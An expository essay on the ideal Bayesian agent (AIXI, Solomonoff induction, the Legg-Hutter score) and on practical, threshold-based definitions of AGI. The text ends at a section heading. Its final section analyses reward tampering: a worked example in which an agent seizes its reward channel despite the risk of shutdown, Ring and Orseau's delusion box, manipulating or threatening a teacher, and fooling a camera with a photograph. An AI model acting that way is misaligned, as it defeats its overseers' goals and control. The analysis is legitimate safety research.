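# Bayesian superintelligence as a definition of artificial general intelligence, and how it compares with practical definitions

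## What an ideal Bayesian agent is, and what a definition of AGI is for

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for machine intelligence that covers more than one kind of task. People use the term for two rather different things. One is an agent that draws exactly the conclusions its observations support and then acts on them as well as possible. The other is a machine that can do what people can do, at work or on cognitive tests.

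An agent that makes perfect use of evidence is sometimes called a "Bayesian superintelligence". The phrase comes from *That Alien Message*, a 2008 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and is not a standard technical term. "Ideal Bayesian agent" is a plainer name for the same thing. The closest formal version is AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence describes a similar agent, the "optimal Bayesian agent". According to *Introspective Bayes*, a forum post about it, Bostrom's agent starts with a probability for every possible world that a computer program could describe.

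### The parts of the ideal agent

An agent takes actions in an environment, which returns an observation after each action, often with a number called the reward. The agent's history is everything it has done and observed so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, including those that will never happen. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, builds the classical picture of a rational agent from these pieces, together with a set of beliefs and a utility function.

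The beliefs are probabilities over hypotheses. A hypothesis here is an account of the environment definite enough to give a probability to each thing the agent might see next. The probability that the agent gives a hypothesis before an observation is its prior, and the probability afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior = prior × (probability of the observation under this hypothesis) ÷ (probability of the observation overall)

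The divisor is the average probability of the observation under all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. So a hypothesis gains probability if the observation was more likely under it than this average, and loses probability if it was less likely. The posterior is then the prior for the next observation.

To choose actions, the agent needs an objective as well as beliefs. The objective is either the reward it receives or a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The expected value of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The ideal agent picks the policy with the highest expected value, and its objective stays fixed.

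The usual justification for maximising average utility, rather than, say, worst-case utility, is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine restates. Suppose an agent can compare any two gambles, has no preference cycles, does not abruptly reverse its preferences when a probability changes slightly, and keeps its preference between two gambles when the same third gamble is mixed into both. Then it behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. Levine adds a practical argument against cycles, since an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each trade around the loop and end up poorer. The theorem does not restrict what the utility function contains, so an ideal agent may want anything.

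### Two levers

Suppose an agent faces a machine with two levers and wants to maximize its total payout. One lever is familiar and pays 1 with probability 0.55. The other is new and pays 1 with probability either 0.8 or 0.2. The agent gives each of these hypotheses a prior of 0.5.

When only one pull is left, the new lever has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. The familiar lever's is 0.55, so the agent pulls the familiar one.

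With two pulls left the agent has to work out what it would believe after the first one. Suppose it tries the new lever and the lever pays. The overall probability of a payout was 0.50, so the posterior for the good hypothesis is

0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8

and the bad hypothesis keeps the other 0.2. The new lever's expected value on the next pull is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. That beats 0.55, and the agent stays with it. If the lever does not pay, the posteriors swap round, the expected value falls to 0.32, and the agent goes back to the familiar lever. The two results are equally likely, so the plan as a whole is worth

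0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.115

against 1.10 for pulling the familiar lever twice.

| Plan for two pulls | First pull | Second pull | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar lever both times | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Familiar lever, then new lever | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| New lever both times, whatever happens | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| New lever, then whichever looks better | 0.50 | 0.615 | 1.115 |

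The agent gives up 0.05 on the first pull to learn about the new lever, and expects to gain 0.065 on the second by using what it learned. Exploration follows from the same calculation as its other choices, so it doesn't need a separate rule for exploring, such as choosing at random now and then, as many practical learning programs do. When one pull remains, the agent stops exploring because there is no later decision for the information to improve. Information is worth more when more pulls remain. With three left, the best plan that starts with the new lever is worth 1.738, compared with 1.65 for pulling the familiar one three times.

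Levine argues that an agent of this kind values information only as a means to its goals, and determines that value by planning. He contrasts it with the active predictor, a neuroscience model in which an agent values information for its own sake and looks only one step ahead. He describes this as a less computationally demanding substitute for planning.

The exploring plan is "best" only in the sense that it has the highest expected payoff under the agent's prior. If the new lever is the good one, the plan earns 1.55 on average. If it is the bad one, the plan earns 0.68, well below the 1.10 expected from pulling the familiar lever twice. The figure of 1.115 is the average of the two cases, weighted by the agent's even starting odds. Had the agent started with a probability of 0.48 for the good hypothesis instead of 0.5, the exploring plan's expected payoff would have been just under 1.10,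 and the agent would have pulled the familiar lever twice and learned nothing about the other. Both agents apply Bayes' rule correctly and differ only in their priors.

The agent's choice depends just as much on its objective. If an agent with the same beliefs and a single pull is rewarded only for correctly reporting afterwards which kind of lever the new one is, it will pull the new lever instead of the familiar one, because seeing one result from it raises the chance of a correct report from 0.5 to 0.8.

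Considering every possible history also takes a lot of computation. Each pull has two possible actions and two possible results, so it multiplies the number of histories by four, giving 16 for two pulls and about 1.1 trillion for twenty. This problem has shortcuts because only the count of wins and losses matters, but an arbitrary environment may not have any. Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback of the classical picture, because exact updating is very computationally demanding and the number of possible futures grows exponentially.

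### How much evidence can yield

Yudkowsky's essay is mostly about the updating half of the agent. In it, a civilisation with an average IQ of 140 sees stars change brightness in a pattern that carries one bit per second. It collects 4,194,304 bits in about a month and a half, then receives nothing for ten years. Its scientists work out that the bits form a picture of another universe, and over the following decades they reconstruct a good part of that universe's physics. Yudkowsky argues that even these people infer far less than the data would allow.

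He does accept that one more bit of data can remove, on average, at most half of the remaining probability. If eight hypotheses are equally likely and each predicts the next bit with certainty, a bit on which they split four to four eliminates half of them whatever its value, and three such even splits in a row can single out one hypothesis. A bit on which they split seven to one eliminates seven only one time in eight, and on average it eliminates less than a quarter of them. Noisy evidence is weaker still. A single result from the new lever gives only about 0.28 bits of information about which kind of lever it is.

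Yudkowsky's standard of perfect inference is Solomonoff induction, which applies Bayes' rule to every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight at the start. On that basis he claims that a Bayesian superintelligence could think of general relativity after watching a few frames of a falling apple. That claim depends heavily on the choice of prior. The halving limit is much more secure because it follows from probability theory alone, but it limits only inference. Solomonoff induction only predicts, so an agent also needs an objective and a way to plan, as in the lever example. Hutter added these to Solomonoff induction to get AIXI.

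### Where the term AGI comes from

The term "artificial general intelligence" has a separate and much more practical history. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can reason with general knowledge, and that can be used in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include running a mine, flying an aircraft and planning a battle. He added that such systems need not resemble the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in these tasks.

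The term did not spread from Gubrud's paper. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI under the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out in 2005, and Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper a few years after he had started using the term. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) credits the coinage to Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss together. Gubrud's use is earlier on either account.

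Legg later developed a formal measure of intelligence with Hutter, based on AIXI. He therefore had a hand in both the popular name "AGI" and the mathematics, which may be partly why people so easily treat them as one subject. Goertzel acknowledges in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that AGI has no broadly accepted precise definition, only several closely related ones.

### Limit, scale and threshold

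Some of that disagreement is about what a definition should do. A definition of intelligence can name a limit that no system exceeds, supply a scale for comparing systems, or set a threshold that a given system either meets or misses. For speed, the limit is the speed of light, the scale is kilometres per hour, and the number on a road sign is a threshold. A definition that sets a threshold need not compete with one that names a limit.

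*From AGI to ASI* (2026) distinguishes between a threshold, a scale and a limit of intelligence. The threshold is "AGI", a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. The scale is the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average performance across all computable tasks. The limit is AIXI, the agent that by definition gets the highest possible score. The threshold is set separately from the score, because nothing in the score marks out the human level as special. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Goertzel calling the human level "an arbitrary point".

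Arbitrary thresholds can still be useful. A contract whose terms change when AGI arrives needs a yes-or-no answer, as does a forecast that someone must eventually mark right or wrong, and neither a limit nor a scale gives one. But a threshold only works if its details are specified, and "human-level" leaves most of them open. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) grades definitions by how well they let an outsider judge a claim, and it gives those based on human performance only a partial mark for measurability. These definitions don't specify which tests to use, how to combine the results or what counts as success. Whoever makes the claim has to decide, and can choose tests that suit the system. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that OpenAI's wording, "most economically valuable work", leaves open both which tasks qualify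 and how many make "most".

Anyone with a scale can choose a point on it as a threshold. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) does this openly. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and sets a minimum score for every family at every level. A system's score in a family is its worst result there, and it must meet all the minimums to reach a level, so strong reasoning does not make up for poor memory. These thresholds are explicit enough for anyone to dispute, which is an advantage over a phrase like "human-level". They are still choices, however. The "AGI" level, for example, requires sustained self-improvement without human help, which a definition based on paid work need not mention.

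Confusing the different purposes of a definition leads to unproductive arguments. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to calling a human-centred definition general, since human abilities cover only a small part of what an intelligence might do. It points out that Legg and Hutter preferred the phrase "universal intelligence" for this reason. This is a fair objection to the word "general", and Goertzel grants that no real system will ever be totally general, but it does not show that the human level is a bad threshold. An employer cannot use a machine's average performance over all computable tasks to judge whether it can take over a job.

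Even a threshold can conflate how intelligent a system is with how general it is. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that these are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. He thinks AGI arrived with those models, years before most companies claimed it. Requiring human-level skill as well as breadth puts the date later, and requiring better-than-human skill puts it later still.

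In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man named a definition, test or threshold. Until they do, no test result for Astra can show whether they are right.

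## General intelligence defined by the ideal agent

General intelligence can be defined without reference to people as success at pursuing goals across all kinds of environments, which ranks the ideal Bayesian agent highest. Supporters of this definition must first show that an agent facing uncertainty needs probabilities and a single utility function, which several theorems come close to establishing.

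### Why probabilities, and why one objective

The best-known argument that degrees of belief should follow the probability axioms uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the argument to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability". In an example from the encyclopedia, an agent believes both a statement and its negation to degree 0.51. It will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the statement is true, and the same for a matching bet on the negation. A bookmaker who sells it both bets collects $1.02 and pays out $1 whether or not the statement is true. If the two degrees of belief added up to 1, as the axioms require, the bets would together cost $1 and the agent would lose nothing.

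A similar argument applies to Bayes' rule. The new lever has an even chance of paying on the first pull, and if it pays, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is good from 0.5 to 0.8. Suppose an agent plans to raise it only to 0.6. Before the pull, a bookmaker sells the agent two tickets. One costs 80 cents and returns a dollar if the lever is good, with a full refund if this pull does not pay. The other costs 10 cents and returns 20 cents if the pull pays. Both prices are fair by the agent's probabilities at the time. If the pull does not pay, the agent gets its refund and loses the 10 cents it spent on the second ticket. If the pull pays, the agent collects 20 cents and sells the first ticket back for 60 cents, which it now considers a fair price. It has spent 90 cents and recovered 80, so it loses 10 cents either way. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott, 2008) works through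 three bets of this kind that cost the agent two cents in every case.

Both arguments assume that the agent trades at prices equal to its degrees of belief, and that it will buy two bets together whenever it would buy each alone. The argument for updating also assumes that the bookmaker knows the agent's plan and that the agent knows what it might learn. The agent can easily know this when a lever either pays or doesn't. According to the PhilArchive abstract of J. Dmitri Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* (2019), the theorems behind this argument rest on non-trivial assumptions about what evidence the agent might acquire.

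Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, objects to arguments that support a rule about beliefs by connecting beliefs to preferences. It is not clear that preferences have anything to do with whether a belief is reasonable. This is a serious problem for a theory of knowledge, but it matters less for a definition of an agent's intelligence, because an agent acts on its beliefs and can lose as a result.

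The physicist Richard Cox justified probability theory without appealing to betting. In 1946 he assumed that a single real number measures how plausible a statement is, that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B given A, and that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A. With some technical conditions added, any system that meets these assumptions can be rescaled to follow the rules of probability. The result depends heavily on the assumption of a single number. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that holds only a range for some statement, say from 0.3 to 0.6, so it gives that agent no reason to adopt a single number.

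An agent also needs a rule for acting on its probabilities. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem provides one, but as Fishburn notes, it bypasses subjective probability. The odds of its gambles are given, as in roulette. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory doesn't assume any odds. It starts from an agent's preferences between acts whose results depend on an unknown state of the world, and derives both a probability for each state and a utility for each result. Savage's most important condition is that if two acts have the same result in some states, the agent should compare them only by their results in the other states. An agent that meets all his conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of one utility function under one set of probabilities.

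The single utility function comes largely from the assumption that the agent can compare any two gambles. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* calls this assumption completeness and lists it first among the four axioms. An agent that cares about both safety and output, but has no way to weigh one against the other, can't always make the comparison. The reference entry *Decision Theory* explains why opinions on completeness differ. If a preference is just a record of what the agent chooses, completeness holds automatically, because the agent always ends up choosing something. If a preference is a judgement that one option is better, the entry treats completeness as open to doubt.

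The assumption that the objective stays fixed goes beyond these theorems, which describe preferences at one moment. The usual argument for it is another example of losing trades. An agent that prefers A to B today, and will predictably prefer B to A tomorrow, may pay to swap B for A today and pay again to swap back tomorrow. These arguments don't determine which prior the agent should use, but Hutter's theory specifies one.

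### Prediction with the universal prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to predict sequences with all computable hypotheses at once. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write his predictor as a weighted mixture:

ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x), with the usual weights w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

Here x is the sequence so far, ν is one hypothesis, ν(x) is the probability it assigns to x, and ξ (xi) is the mixture. K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the hypothesis, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each extra bit halves its weight. To predict the next symbol, the predictor divides the mixture's probability for the extended sequence by its probability for x, which amounts to applying Bayes' rule to all the hypotheses at once.

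Suppose a 100-bit program generates a string of zeros and ones without any randomness, and the predictor always guesses the bit to which the mixture assigns the higher probability. When a guess is wrong, the mixture had given the correct bit a probability of at most one half, so the mixture's probability for the sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability starts at no more than 1 and can never drop below 2^(−100), the weight of the program generating the string. The predictor can therefore make at most 100 mistakes, however long the string runs.

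Solomonoff's bound extends this to sequences with chance in them. Let μ (mu) be the true distribution, which has to be computable. As μ is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, ξ always gives a sequence at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. The expected logarithm of the ratio between them can then never exceed K(μ) × ln 2, no matter how many symbols arrive. At each step the squared gap between the two predictions is at most half of that step's share of the logarithm. Adding up all the steps gives

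Σ E[(ξ(next bit is 1) − μ(next bit is 1))²] ≤ ½ × ln 2 × K(μ)

where the sum runs over every time step and E is the average over sequences that μ might produce. For a distribution with a 100-bit description, the total squared error over an infinite future is at most about 35. A prediction that is off by 0.1 uses up 0.01 of this, so on average the predictor can be that far off about 3,470 times at most. The bound does not say when those errors come, and they could all come early or be spread over a very long time.

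This is a remarkable guarantee for a method that starts with no knowledge of its subject. But it depends on K, which varies with the choice of reference machine and which no program can compute. It also assumes that predictions don't affect the sequence, whereas an agent's actions affect what it sees next.

### From prediction to action

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole of AIXI in one line. The agent and its environment take turns in numbered cycles, and in cycle k the agent chooses its action by

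aₖ := arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each "max" and "Σ" show what the agent is choosing or adding over.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k | the current cycle |
| m | the last cycle the agent plans for, its horizon |
| aₖ, oₖ, rₖ | the action, observation and reward in cycle k |
| U | the reference machine |
| q | a program for U, which represents one possible environment |
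| ℓ(q) | the length of q in bits |
| U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | the condition that q, given these actions, outputs exactly these observations and rewards |
| Σ | the sum over all the possibilities in the brackets that follow |
| max | the highest value that any choice of this action gives |
| arg max | the action that gives the highest value |
| := | "is defined as" |

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum applies the universal prior by adding up the weights of all programs that would produce a particular history, which consists of the real past and one imagined future. A program that would have produced a different past contributes nothing, so the agent learns by ruling out programs that contradict its experience. The programs are all deterministic, but Hutter points out that noisy environments need no separate treatment because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic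 ones.

Suppose only three programs still fit the past, of 10, 11 and 13 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 4 to 1. One cycle remains, and the agent can press a left or a right button. The left button earns 0 if the 10-bit program is the true environment and 1 if either of the others is. The right button earns 0.5 under the 10-bit program and 0 under the other two. The expected reward is 5/13, or 0.38, for the left button and 4/13, or 0.31, for the right. The agent presses the left one, even though the simplest and most probable program says that this will earn nothing. If a reward of 1 arrives, the 10-bit program drops out and the other two now have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. (The formula leaves out the division by 13. It is the same for every action and does not affect which is best.)

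The rest of the line is planning. The agent adds up the rewards from now to the horizon, alternating between averaging over what it might observe and picking the best action, in the order in which events will happen. The order matters because if all the maximising came first, the agent would have to commit to a full list of actions before seeing any results. In the two-lever problem, the gain from 1.10 to 1.115 came entirely from waiting for the first result before choosing the second pull.

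Hutter argues that this makes AIXI a complete theory, unlike ordinary Bayesian statistics, which leaves the prior open. This is nearly right, but someone still has to choose the reference machine and the horizon. *From AGI to ASI* accepts that no way of weighing near-term rewards against long-term ones is uniquely best for a task without a set end.

### What "optimal" means here

No agent, including AIXI, can get the highest reward in every environment. Suppose an agent faces two doors, one leading to a steady reward and the other to a room with no reward and no exit. If the left door is the good one in one environment and the right door is the good one in another, an agent that can't tell which environment it is in will fail in one of them, whichever door it picks. Comparing agents therefore requires some way of averaging over environments. AIXI is optimal in the sense that it gets the highest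 expected reward when environments are weighted by the universal prior.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a game in which a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks you "Yes or No?" about each in turn. You get the note if you say yes, and he keeps it if you say no. After twelve rounds, any sensible person says yes, but in the thirteenth the man shoots anyone who does. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means taking the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows, and that this can still end in failure. A definition based on average results across environments reflects this, whereas one based on results in a single environment would not.

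Hutter lists two other kinds of optimality. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Hutter concedes that some of the notions he considers are weaker than he would like, and we can infer little from this one about how much reward the agent gets. The second, stronger result is that a variant of AIXI eventually accumulates as much reward as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Legg and Hutter claim this for AIXI itself, in every environment where a general agent could do it, but the later, more cautious claim about a variant is safer. Neither version helps an agent once it has made a mistake it can't undo.

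The strong guarantee for prediction also does not simply carry over to AIXI. Hutter remarks that, curiously, only weak and limited results have been proved about how well AIXI predicts when it is rewarded for correct predictions, although one might expect it to excel.

### From a verbal definition to a score

The ideal agent sets an upper limit on intelligence, but a definition of intelligence should also cover chess programs, dogs and people. Legg and Hutter started with ten definitions of human intelligence from psychology, by Alfred Binet, David Wechsler and others, and looked for what they had in common. In all of them, an individual interacts with its surroundings and succeeds at something. Most also stress learning, which implies that the surroundings can be unpredictable. Legg and Hutter condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in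 a wide range of environments." They then expressed each phrase mathematically.

The definition uses a reward signal to represent goals. A tester can't explain a goal in words to every possible agent, but can reward an agent for getting closer to the goal, as people do when training dogs. The agent's goal is always to get reward, and the environment determines what earns it, so the same setup can represent a game of chess or a maze.

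Legg and Hutter formalize "ability to achieve" as expected total reward, but which agent has the higher total can depend on how long they run. For example, one agent earns 0.9 in every cycle, while another spends 80 cycles exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the totals are 90 and 36, and the explorer only catches up at cycle 640. A common solution is to discount later rewards by a constant factor per cycle. With a factor of 0.95, however, the agent in effect plans only about 20 cycles ahead, and whatever the factor, some tasks require planning further ahead. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. How quickly an agent must succeed then depends on how each environment spreads its rewards over time.

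Legg and Hutter took "a wide range of environments" to mean all computable ones. An environment that no program can describe could never appear in a test, and they know of no physical law that requires one. There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. To choose the weights, Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, which ordinary intelligence tests already reward. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 next, but anyone who answered 58 would be marked wrong.

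The weight of an environment depends on its complexity rather than its difficulty. An environment with an intricate structure is complex, but it is easy if it pays the full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight by complexity because Occam's razor applies to an agent's hypotheses about the whole environment, including the parts that have no bearing on reward.

The result is the Legg-Hutter score:

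Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that an agent with policy π can expect in μ, K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and Υ is the Greek capital upsilon. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another gets about a thousandth of the weight.

An agent's score is the weighted sum of its results in separate environments, which equals its expected result in a single environment picked at random according to those weights. The highest score therefore goes to the agent that plans best when it doesn't know which environment it is in and holds the universal prior over them. If rewards are bounded in the same way, that agent is AIXI. This result is expected, since Legg and Hutter derived the score from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built around the AIXI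 equation, so AIXI's first place can't count as evidence for either the score or AIXI. The evidence has to come from the verbal definition and from whether the score ranks familiar agents sensibly.

### How the score ranks simple agents

Legg and Hutter try this on a series of simple agents, arguing from the kinds of pattern each can exploit rather than computing scores.

An agent that acts at random scores lowest, apart from agents that try to do badly. It still gets some reward, because some environments give reward whatever it does, but it doesn't exploit any regularities. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, also scores very low. It earns a lot of reward in chess, but chess is complex enough to have a small weight, and Deep Blue earns almost nothing in other environments. A crude learning program would lose to Deep Blue at chess but scores higher overall, because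 it makes some progress in almost every environment. This program keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, takes the best one 90% of the time, and acts at random otherwise.

The crude learner fails in an environment that rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. Alternating between "up" and "down" would earn every reward, but the learner's table doesn't record its last action. An agent whose table covers the last two actions, observations and rewards succeeds, and Legg and Hutter give it a higher score.

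Both table-keeping agents fail in an environment modelled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in cycle k earns a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the next cycle earns 2^(−k−1), so climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice. The table-keepers consider only the next reward, so they rest, except when they occasionally climb at random. An agent that considers the sum of its next two expected rewards climbs the ladder and ranks higher still.

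The definition ranks random action lowest, followed by simple learning, longer memory and planning. Most people would choose the same order, and the definition produces it without mentioning memory or planning. This is probably the best evidence for the definition, though it covers only toy agents. Legg and Hutter say it is usually difficult to prove which of two more complex agents scores higher. They do not know where humans would rank. Human brains specialise in handling information from human senses, and Legg and Hutter consider it possible that some learning algorithms would outscore people over the full range of environments.

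Legg and Hutter want a measure of intelligence that isn't biased toward humans, so this result would seem odd to anyone who uses "intelligent" to mean "like us". An agent's Legg-Hutter score does not change when another agent appears, whereas an IQ score places a person relative to other people and would have to be recalibrated each time machines improved.

Legg and Hutter answer the complaint that nobody can measure the score exactly by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no pattern, and no finite set of checks can establish that. If they had defined randomness as passing a certain set of checks, someone could have built a patterned sequence that passed them all and so counted as random. Legg and Hutter recommend stating the concept in its strongest form and then looking for better tests of it. Definitions of AGI that name particular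 benchmarks have the same weakness as a definition of randomness based on fixed checks, since a developer can build a system specifically for those benchmarks. However, the comparison doesn't show that the score is the right concept to state, because intelligence lacks the kind of widely accepted definition that most mathematicians use for randomness.

The score also does not depend on how an agent works internally. A gigantic table of stored answers that did well across all environments would count as intelligent, and Legg and Hutter accept this. For the same reason, they refuse to include limits on memory or computing time in the definition. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller.

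### How the ideal is used now

*From AGI to ASI*, by fourteen Google DeepMind researchers including Hutter and Legg, sets AGI at the median human level, although its continuum of intelligence ends in AIXI, which it calls Universal AI. It places artificial superintelligence (ASI) between AGI and that limit. To illustrate the level of ASI, it describes a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

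Setting thresholds looks like a concession by the score's inventors, since Hutter argued in 2012 that measures of intelligence are more natural than definitions that sort agents into intelligent and unintelligent at an arbitrary threshold. The DeepMind report explains that the exact position of a threshold on a continuum matters little as long as AGI and ASI are far apart. The report uses the score to show what happens as one judges systems on wider and wider sets of tasks, and says it does not use the score literally. It couldn't, because nobody knows the score of a median human. The two "levels" on the continuum therefore come from comparisons with people, while the theory provides the continuum's direction and end point.

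It also changes what a fair comparison looks like. AIXI is a learning algorithm that begins with the universal prior and no facts about our world. Hutter says that a robot with an AIXI brain would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery. A trained language model has already learned from a vast amount of human text. A newly started AIXI, with no data on English, would fail a bar exam that such a model passes, but this wouldn't show which of them learns better. *From AGI to ASI* proposes two fair comparisons. One compares AIXI with a model's architecture and training algorithm together, and scores both on the total reward they earn over a lifetime of learning. The other gives AIXI the model's training data first and then compares it with the finished model.

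Even then, a specialised algorithm, such as a large neural network trained in the usual way, may outperform AIXI on a particular benchmark or a narrow set of tasks because it suits them. AIXI is guaranteed to come out ahead eventually as the set of tasks widens towards all computable ones. The report does not specify how wide the set must be for this to happen, which is what one would want to know for practical purposes.

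Someone interested only in tasks that matter to people could limit the list to those. The report warns that excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, and suggests giving the favoured tasks more weight instead. This keeps the mathematics but brings human interests into a measure that appealed because it didn't depend on them.

### Where the objective comes from

AIXI is designed to maximize reward, which it receives through a channel. A chess program can't alter this channel because it is part of the rules, but in the physical world the channel is a wire, a memory cell or a person with a button, and an agent might be able to tamper with it. Legg and Hutter note that if an agent had complete control over its rewards, it could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare with taking drugs, and their framework "would become meaningless". They think a more accurate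 model would have a separate goal system that reads the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly, but for simplicity they make the goal system part of the environment.

Making the reward channel part of the environment doesn't stop an agent from seizing it. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per cycle, while seizing the channel takes three cycles without reward and then yields 1.0 in every cycle. Over 100 cycles, work earns 60 and seizure earns 97. Even if the attempt had a one-in-three chance of getting the agent switched off with no reward, its expected reward would be about 65. An agent that had learned these facts and maximised expected reward would make the attempt. Doing so would raise its Legg-Hutter score, which counts reward regardless of how the agent obtained it.

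Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau developed this objection in 2011 using a "delusion box", a device in the environment that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. They argued that a reward maximiser modelled on AIXI would use the box to feed itself the highest reward. Hutter had thought that AIXI would probably not "take drugs", because an addict's death would cut off its future reward, but he refers readers to Ring and Orseau. His reply works only if seizing control of the reward is dangerous enough, which in the example above means a chance of being switched off above about 38%. A capable planner would also look for ways to reduce that danger, and Hutter's list of questions about an AIXI robot includes whether it would manipulate or threaten its teacher for more reward.

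By 2025 Hutter had taken this worry further, writing with Wyeth that AIXI's drive for reward would arguably lead it to seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose. Wyeth and Hutter also note that developers now train frontier systems mainly to predict text, though reinforcement learning remains important, so there is less reason than in 2000 to build reward into the theory. They replace reward with a utility function that assigns a number directly to a history of actions and observations. The agent still plans using the universal prior, but it now picks the policy with the highest expected utility. Because the environment no longer has to send rewards, there is no reward channel for the agent to seize.

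Not every utility function has a best policy. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent earns a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t. Waiting one more step is always slightly better, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing, so any policy can be improved on. They prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future can change the total utility only slightly.

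The mixture itself also poses a problem, because some of its programs predict a history up to a certain point and then produce no further output, and no algorithm can exclude them in advance. The probabilities of the possible next observations therefore add up to less than 1. One can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it is just as natural to interpret it as ignorance about what comes next, and they consider an agent that assumes the worst possible continuation.

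The two readings can lead to different actions. In another of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent can take a safe action that earns 1 or a risky one that earns 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(−t). If an ending means death, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. Under the ignorance reading, the agent expects at least the smallest possible reward, here 1, at each step after an ending. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this makes the risky policy worth more. Its value becomes 4/3, so the agent now takes the risk, even though its probabilities and rewards are unchanged. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death, and they describe their analysis as exploratory.

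A utility function over histories does not fully answer Ring and Orseau's objection either, because the agent knows the world only through its observations. If the function gives a high value to histories in which a camera shows a clean room, the agent can get that value by putting a photograph of a clean room in front of the lens. Ring and Orseau made this argument about agents that pursue a goal instead of a reward, and concluded that these would use the delusion box too. A utility function over the actual state of the room would avoid the problem, but the agent would need a way to identify "the room" inside each of the programs it uses as hypotheses. AIXI's definition does not include one.

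The Legg-Hutter score counts only reward, so an agent that perfectly maximises its own utility function and ignores the reward signal may score low, even though it is an ideal Bayesian agent. Judging each agent by its own utility function instead would give a perfect score to an agent that values every history as highly as possible, even if it did nothing.

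## The definitions that companies, contracts and forecasters use

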